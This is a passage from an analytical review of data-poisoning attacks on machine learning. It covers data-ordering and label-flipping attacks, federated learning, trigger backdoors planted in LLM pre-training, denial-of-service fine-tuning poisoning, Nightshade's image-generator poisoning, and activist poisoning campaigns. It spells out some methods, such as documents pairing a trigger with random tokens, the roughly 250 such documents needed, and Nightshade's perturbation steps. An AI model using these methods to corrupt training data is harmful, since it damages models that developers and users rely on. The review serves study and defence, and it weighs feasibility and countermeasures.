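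Their defence then corrects the suspicious images by changing the pixels in the direction that lowers the loss. It leaves the other images largely alone, because correcting clean images reduces accuracy. The attack did the most harm in federated learning where the server receives only gradients. The defence would not help there, because it needs the images themselves. An attacker who knew about the test might try to make images that produce similar outputs from both copies of the model.

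### Changing only the order of the data

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues broke training without altering any images or labels. Their attacker operates inside the data pipeline, for example in the software that draws random batches or reads files from disk, and doesn't need to see the victim's model or know the dataset in advance.

During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on normally, records it, and trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. From the second epoch, the attacker ranks the data by the surrogate's loss and feeds it to the victim model in a harmful order. The order may run from low loss to high or from high to low, or it may alternate between the two ends of the ranking.

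Order matters because each step of SGD starts from the weights that the previous step left behind. After N batches with losses L_1 to L_N, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1}\approx\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1)+\eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

Changing the order changes the double sum but not the first sum. The attacker can do more harm when gradients differ more from batch to batch. Rearranging whole batches doesn't change how much they differ, but sorting individual images into new batches makes the differences much larger, because one batch may then hold only images that are easy for the network and another only images that it gets wrong.

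The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 images. Each range covers the four orders tested. In the last column, the attacker works with newly drawn batches and newly cropped and rotated images in every epoch.

| Order of the data | Same data every epoch | Data redrawn every epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | – |
| Whole batches rearranged | 78–80% | 89–90% |
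| Images sorted into new batches | 26–31% | 11–35% |

Rearranging whole batches never cost more than about 15 points on CIFAR-10, even with larger batches. The two results near chance level, 10.55% and 10.66%, come from sorting individual images. (A second 10.66% in their results is for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so guessing would score only 1%.)

Each of these figures comes from the epoch with the lowest test loss. Shumailov and colleagues report that when the attacker sorted individual images, this was the first epoch, before the attack had started. A run with 35% accuracy and a run with 10.55% therefore differ mainly in how much the network learned from the clean first epoch. They also report that accuracy was close to guessing in almost all later epochs, which is better evidence of the attack's effect.

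That statement covers both image datasets, but the CIFAR-100 figures are hard to reconcile with it. With redrawn data and batches of 32, the networks fitted at least 94% of the training images and scored 57–62% on test images, compared with 76% when trained in random order. They can hardly have learned that much in one clean epoch. A text classifier that sorted news stories into four topics also stayed above chance, scoring 37% in the worst case, so only the CIFAR-10 results point to a useless model.

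The CIFAR-10 network was trained with Adam, the optimizer that had protected the convolutional network from Bouaziz and colleagues' poisoned images. But Shumailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1, about a hundred times the usual one, and unusual settings for Adam's running averages. At each step, the average of the gradients kept 0.99 of its previous value, while the average of their squares kept only 0.9. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second. After a run of large gradients, this divisor shrinks faster than the average gradient, which can produce oversized steps. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attack needs a sufficiently high learning rate, so a learner with ordinary settings may be less vulnerable.

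The model recovered, slowly, once the attack stopped. In another experiment, the attacker interfered only in the tenth epoch, and the data then arrived in random order again. Accuracy dropped sharply and climbed back over many epochs. After one such attack, which rearranged whole batches, the network was still 3 points behind at epoch 100. An attacker who wants the model to stay at chance level has to keep control of the order. (Li and colleagues' 2026 test, which moved at most 100 chosen examples to the front of training, cost about a point.)

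An outsider who uploads images to the web can't carry out this attack, because the attacker has to choose the contents of every batch. Whoever trains the network can prevent it by checking that the batches are random. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a rigged source of random numbers can also break an otherwise secure system.

### Choosing which labels to flip

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi restrict the attacker to changing labels, as a dishonest annotator might. The attacker can access a fraction k of each batch and change up to a fraction b of the labels there, so at most a fraction kb of all labels are wrong. The attacker also knows the current weights and the gradient that the clean batch would produce.

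They look for labels that make the poisoned gradient agree as little as possible with the clean one, Δ. In softmax regression (logistic regression with several classes), Δ has one row per class, and giving image x the label c adds −Δ_c·x to the agreement, up to a constant factor. The gain from changing the true label y to the best wrong one is therefore

$$\Gamma=\max_c\;\Delta_c\cdot x-\Delta_y\cdot x$$

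The attacker computes Γ for every accessible image and changes the labels with the largest gains until the budget runs out.

Under this rule, the attacker picks the label whose score a clean training step would lower most. A clean step lowers the score of class c on image x by the learning rate times Δ_c·x. If Δ_c·x for a picture of a 3 is −0.3 for the correct label and 0.4 for the label "8", changing the label to 8 gains 0.7. If another picture would gain only 0.1 and the attacker can change only one label, the attacker relabels the 3.

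El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice within the budget gives a lower agreement at that step. Each image contributes separately to the total, so taking the largest gains must be best. The proof covers softmax regression with a plain average of the gradients. It doesn't cover neural networks or the accuracy of the finished model, and a series of best single steps may not be the best attack over a whole run.

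They tested the rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training each model for 200 epochs and averaging six runs. The chosen flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips, both for logistic regression and for a two-layer network. For a fixed number of flips, an attacker with access to more of the data did more harm because it had more images to choose from.

They also replaced the plain average with more robust aggregators, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and attacked the two-layer network. The chosen flips still lowered accuracy, and did nearly as much damage as A Little Is Enough, an attack that sends false gradients. The comparison slightly favours label flipping, because the budget counts only the changed labels and the attacker may have access to many more. The trimmed mean discarded only the top and bottom 10% of values, while the attacker's share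 went up to 45%, far more than this defence could filter out.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi call the loss of accuracy "substantial" and say that changing 5% of the labels can make training unstable. They do not claim that any run reached chance level. The attack continued throughout training, and they did not test whether the model recovered afterwards.

There is reason to expect less harm from label flips than from invented images. The researchers scaled every image to length 1, so in softmax regression no label can give an image a gradient longer than √2. The attacker therefore can't throw the weights far off course with one enormous gradient, as the images in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments apparently did. In the label-flipping experiments, the attacker's gradients were on average at most 3% longer than honest ones. This makes the attack hard to spot by gradient length, but it also limits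 the harm each flip can do.

### Wrong labels on machines with different data

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi gave every machine a random sample of the same data. Peng and colleagues, who showed that a plain average can resist wrong labels better than robust aggregators, also studied machines with very different data. Their proof relies on the same limit on gradient length, which restricts how far a machine with wrong labels can pull the average.

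Their bounds describe how far training remains from a stationary point on the honest data. If the share of poisoned machines rises from 10% to 30%, the bound becomes 9 times as large for the plain average, 36 times for the trimmed mean, and 441 times for FABA, a rule that removes outliers one at a time. These factors apply when the machines' data differ strongly. They concern gradients, so they don't translate directly into lost accuracy.

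In the experiments, one of ten machines had wrong labels. When all the machines held similar data, most methods stayed close to the accuracy of clean training, but the plain average did noticeably worse than the others on logistic regression. The plain average was clearly the best method only when each machine held a single class. In that setting, every method lost accuracy, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

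In that extreme split, the poisoned machine holds every example of its class, so no aggregator could learn the class correctly. The trimmed mean is also unsuitable because evidence about each class comes from only one machine and looks like an outlier. Its failure therefore reflects a poor match between the defence and the data more than the power of wrong labels. A server operator who expects mislabelled data should find out how much the participants' data differ before choosing an aggregator.

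### Was the 2025 attack the first?

Bouaziz and colleagues' broad claim to have made the first availability attack on neural networks by data poisoning is wrong, because Fowl and colleagues had already made one in 2021. That same year, Shumailov and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to near chance by changing the order of its training data, although one could object that this isn't poisoning, since the examples themselves stay the same. If a large drop in accuracy is enough to count as an availability attack, there are even more earlier ones, including Pang and colleagues' attack with altered images.

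The narrower claim in Bouaziz and colleagues' abstract stands because none of the earlier experiments meets all its conditions. The attacker must supply a minority of the data, submit only valid examples, and bring the network to chance level while the remaining examples stay clean. Shumailov and colleagues' attacker controlled every batch. Pang and colleagues came closest, but their most destructive attacks used false gradients, and their altered images left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 66% or higher.

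Before 2025, Pang and colleagues' attacker had also adapted poisoned images to the current weights. It altered up to 100% of the images in each batch but did far less damage than Bouaziz and colleagues did with 1%. Pang and colleagues' attacker had to keep the images close to real photographs and hide the damage until the last step, and their ResNet-18 had normalisation layers that the smaller network in the 2025 attack lacked. Running the 2025 attack on the same ResNet-18 would help to show how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from the freedom to submit unrecognisable images.

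## Evidence from large models and deployed systems

Most of the networks in the experiments so far were image classifiers trained on 60,000 pictures or fewer. Language models and image generators learn from far larger datasets, which developers mostly scrape from the web. Scraping gives outsiders more ways to add poison, but the size of the datasets dilutes whatever they add.

Uselessness needs a different test in a language model. These models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that researchers often retrain, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so assigning every token the same probability would give a loss of 10.8. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequency would have a lower loss but still be useless.

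### Gibberish after a trigger

Very small amounts of poison can make a language model write gibberish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained the larger models on more clean text, using about 20 tokens per weight in most runs. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

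Adding 100 of these documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues measured the output's perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 means visibly worse text, and adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity by more than 200.

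Developers normally follow this first stage, called pre-training, with post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether such an attack survives post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poison, the finished chatbots gave gibberish answers to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and the attack still worked when the poisoned share was 0.001%.

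Without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots' answers had the same perplexity as clean chatbots' answers. These attacks are backdoors and did not make the models useless.

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but clean text rarely contains a rare trigger, so it does little to counteract the poisoning. 250 documents is therefore a poor estimate of how many an availability attack would need. One could measure the difference by using increasingly common triggers, from a rare string to an everyday word, and counting the poisoned documents each one requires.

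Zhang, Rando and colleagues also tried an attack with no trigger. They added conversations that favoured one product over another or gave a false answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California. The chatbots became more likely to give the attacker's answer to any user, but only on the chosen comparisons.

*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on a small dataset. The attack cost less than a dollar and used one poisoned example to make OpenAI's GPT-4o produce repetitive outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before. This affects availability in the other sense, by making a service slow and expensive.

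### Random text in the training data

Training on random text with no trigger tests for general failure more directly. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on web text mixed with random tokens. With 20% noise, the loss on clean text rose by about 1%. On four text classification tasks, linear classifiers trained on the models' features averaged 71.3% accuracy with 20% noise and 71.2% with none.

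Adding pages of gibberish to the training data does little damage. One proposed explanation is that random text is so unlike real text that learning it hardly interferes with predictions about real text.

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, used harsher noise, replacing up to half of the tokens that GPT-2 was learning to predict with random ones. The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. The model became noticeably worse, but its loss remained far below 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary.

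However, that model was trained with adjusted settings. With the usual batch size, training did not converge once a third of the tokens were wrong. Peng and Jin had to double the batch size at that level, and multiply it by twelve when half the tokens were wrong, so that the noise averaged out. They also trained the noisy models for longer, to give each one the same amount of clean text. Their figures show how well a model can perform if the developer notices the problem and adjusts the training. A developer who changed nothing might have ended up with a failed run.

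In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied when such failures happen. They inserted random tokens into the training documents of models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

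A model with 540 million weights never diverged at 30% noise and always diverged at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily. One with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in three out of 20 runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise. The most harmful noise used five different tokens, and it made little difference which five. Ru and colleagues had drawn their noise from the whole vocabulary, which may be why none of their models collapsed.

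These runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and limited the length of each batch's gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues' SGD runs had neither safeguard. Evidently, using both does not guarantee stable training, even when the bad data is random and not designed to do harm.

Another safeguard, QK-layernorm, worked much better. A language model computes a score for each pair of tokens, and these scores determine which earlier tokens it uses. In the runs that diverged, some of these scores had grown very large, which can make the model attend to only one token. QK-layernorm rescales the numbers that go into the scores. When Zhang, Garg and colleagues added it to the 540-million-weight model, no run diverged, even at 70% noise.

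The result at 5% noise comes closer to a general failure than the backdoor experiments do, but a model whose loss rises by 0.5 and stays there is not necessarily reduced to guessing. A developer who saw the rise could also clean the data and start again. The attacker would need unusual access, because the noise was spread through the documents themselves and an outsider can usually add only whole pages. Strings made of five repeated tokens would also be easy to filter out.

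### Image generators poisoned concept by concept

The strongest evidence from outside image classification comes from *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which attacked text-to-image models. These models train on hundreds of millions of captioned images, but only a tiny share of the captions mention any one concept, about 0.1% for "dog". An attacker who wants to corrupt only the model's images of dogs has to outweigh only the training images whose captions mention dogs and closely related ones.

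To make a poisoned image, the attacker

1. takes a real photo of a dog with a correct caption,
2. has a clean generator draw a cat, and
3. changes the photo slightly so that a generator's image encoder gives it nearly the same features as the cat.

The third step solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|F(x+\delta)-F(x^{a})\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|\le p$$

where *x* is the photo, *x^a* is the drawing of the cat, *F* is the encoder and *p* limits the visible change. To a person, the result still looks like a dog with the right caption. With 200 such images, Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL) drew the wrong thing more than 84% of the time when asked for the poisoned concept.

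That attack is targeted, but Shan and colleagues then poisoned hundreds of concepts at once, with 100 images for each. They did this while updating SD-XL on new images and while training a smaller generator from scratch on a million images, and tested the models on 20,000 general prompts. In the table, a higher alignment score means the pictures fit their prompts better, and a lower FID means they look more like real images. The shares are calculated from the image counts, and are ranges for SD-XL because the paper gives the number of clean images as 100,000 in one place and 50,000 in another.

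| Model | Concepts poisoned | Poisoned share of training images | Alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL, updated | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SD-XL, updated | 100 | 9–17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SD-XL, updated | 250 | 20–33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SD-XL, updated | 500 | 33–50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| Trained from scratch | 250 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
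| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| Random noise | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 500 concepts poisoned, SD-XL scored almost as badly as random noise. Its pictures also looked like noise for prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "seashell". The model trained from scratch lost about four-fifths of its advantage over noise on the alignment score when 9.1% of its training images were poison. Gradient Canceling left a ResNet-18 with about 79% accuracy at the same contamination level. The two measures can't be compared exactly, but the generator was clearly damaged more.

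This was one-time poisoning. In the main tests, the attacker used the encoder from a clean copy of the victim's model, but poison made with a different model still worked against single concepts, with success rates of at least 72%.

The FID results are weaker evidence than the alignment scores and the sample pictures. Pure noise usually has an FID in the hundreds, so the 49.4 reported for it is surprisingly low, and a model that scores close to 49.4 may not be as bad as noise. Shan and colleagues don't establish why poisoning many separate concepts damages unrelated ones, but they suggest that the conflict between images and captions damages the layers that connect words to parts of a picture.

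Wrong labels alone do not have this effect. Peng and Jin trained a generator on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomly wrong. The share of its pictures that matched the requested class fell from 94% to 41%, which they call catastrophic, but picture quality stayed about the same. Even a generator that copied its training data faithfully would be wrong about half the time, because half of the pictures labelled "dog" did not show dogs. A classifier trained on equally bad labels reached 85% accuracy, since it only has to pick the most likely class.

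A developer whose update fails this badly can go back to the previous version of the model, and Shan and colleagues say there are few alternatives. Further training on clean images may not help much. In one test, they attacked a single concept with 500 poisoned images, and the poison still worked 84% of the time after the model had trained on another 200,000 clean images. Shan and colleagues did not report the same test for a model with hundreds of poisoned concepts.

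One filter removed images with a high loss, and another removed images that did not seem to match their captions. Each caught only 47% of the poisoned images and also flagged 10% of clean images.

A later tool, LightShed, looks for the pattern that Nightshade adds to a picture. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed suppresses the picture's content, estimates the added pattern, and subtracts it from the picture. If the estimate is accurate, this undoes the attack completely, because it leaves a real photo with a correct caption.

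### Federated learning with realistic numbers

Researchers who study attacks on federated learning usually assume 50 to 100 participants, of whom 20% to 50% are dishonest. For a phone keyboard with a billion users, 25% would mean 250 million hacked phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) studied these attacks with more realistic numbers. Drawing on surveys and discussions with experts, they estimated that an attacker who can only poison data could control at most 0.1% of participants, and one who breaks into devices and sends false updates could control at most 0.01%.

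The simulations had 1,000 to 34,000 participants, and the server chose 25 to 50 of them in each round. The table shows accuracy when the server used a plain average.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | False updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

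None of these models is close to useless. When the server used a robust aggregator, accuracy mostly fell by less than one point, even with 1% of participants dishonest. Limiting the length of each update worked as well as the more elaborate defences.

Shejwalkar and colleagues present their results for the plain average as contradicting earlier claims that a single dishonest participant can stop it from working. But Blanchard and colleagues' proof still holds for any round in which the server picks a dishonest participant. If 0.01% of participants are dishonest and the server picks 50 each round, that happens about once in 200 rounds. An attacker picked near the end of training could send one enormous update and ruin the model. The results therefore depend on what the simulated attackers sent, and a server that uses a plain average should at least limit the length of updates.

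The data poisoning results also have a narrower scope. The attackers flipped labels once, before training, and did not design images to do as much damage as possible. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss the kind of attacker Bouaziz and colleagues later studied, arguing that anyone who broke into a phone to read the model's weights would send false updates instead.

They are more worried about small losses. If an attack lowers accuracy from 85% to 80%, the company may never find out, because it doesn't know what accuracy the model would have reached without the attack. A rival might gain more from this small loss than from a collapse that the company would notice and repair.

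### How much of the data an outsider can change

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most language models train on it. Volunteers soon undo most vandalism, but model developers often use periodic copies of the site, so an attacker can make edits just before a copy is taken, before volunteers can undo them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so this attacker could poison about 0.27% of OLMo's training data.

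The table compares that share with the amounts of poison in several experiments.

| Result | Share of poison | Compared with 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, 13-billion-weight model | 0.00016% | about 1,700 times smaller |
| Gibberish after a trigger, surviving post-training | 0.001% | 270 times smaller |
| Small image classifier diverges in three of four runs | 1% of every batch | about 4 times larger |
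| Deep language model diverges in three of 20 runs | 5% | about 19 times larger |
| Image generator loses four-fifths of its advantage over noise | 9.1% | about 34 times larger |

An outsider could easily supply enough poison for a backdoor, but Wikipedia alone would not provide enough for any of the general failures. The classifier attack looks closest to feasible, but it also requires the model's current weights at every training step. An attacker could supply more than the 0.27% by also publishing new websites or posting on forums. But developers filter their data, and gibberish is easier to filter out than false but fluent sentences.

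Small updates to a trained model may be more vulnerable to poisoning than pre-training. The 50,000 poisoned images that ruined SD-XL are less than 0.01% of the more than 600 million it had already been trained on. They did the damage because they made up at least a third of the update. If a developer picks new images at random from the whole web, an attacker would have to control a third of the web's images to get that share. Getting it would be much easier if the developer trained on recent uploads to one site. Shan and colleagues took 94 seconds to make each image, so one graphics processor could make 50,000 in about 54 days.

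### Campaigns against deployed models

Some people are already trying to poison the data used to train image generators. Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as a free app and counted 250,000 downloads in its first five days. That count reflects interest in protecting pictures, or at least curiosity, but not how many poisoned images reached a training set or how they affected the models trained on it.

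Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is more openly hostile. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of poisoned data. According to an insider, the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

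Landymore reports no measured effect on any model. Buggy code is probably harder to filter out than random tokens, because it looks like real code and a checker may have to run it to find the fault. But the web also holds a lot of working code, and crawlers have been collecting code with ordinary bugs for years. Even if the poisoned code passed the filters, the model would most likely just write somewhat worse code. A developer could measure this by training two small models, one with the project's data and one without.

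In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to the model's own mistakes and partly to another campaign, in which a group on the forum Reddit invents stories for AI systems to pick up. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

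One absurd answer does not make a model useless, and this one may not involve data poisoning. DuckDuckGo uses other companies' models to summarise web pages. If the false story came from pages the model was summarising, it did not change the model's weights, and the error would go away once the search engine stopped returning those pages.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an older example that people often describe as poisoning. Microsoft withdrew it in 2016, within about a day of its launch, after Twitter users got it to post offensive messages. In some of these, Tay was repeating what users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. Tay also kept writing readable sentences, so it had become unacceptable to Microsoft but had not been reduced to random guessing.

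A news search in December 2026 for campaigns like Poison Fountain returned statements of their aims and the DuckDuckGo error, but no measurements of damage to a model's general performance. The search was narrow and doesn't rule out other cases. News reports are also unlikely to cover a successful attack, because a developer would normally test a model before release and notice if it had become useless. Evidence would more likely be in a company's private records of failed training runs, and the developers might not know whether the cause was poison, ordinary bad data or a badly chosen learning rate.
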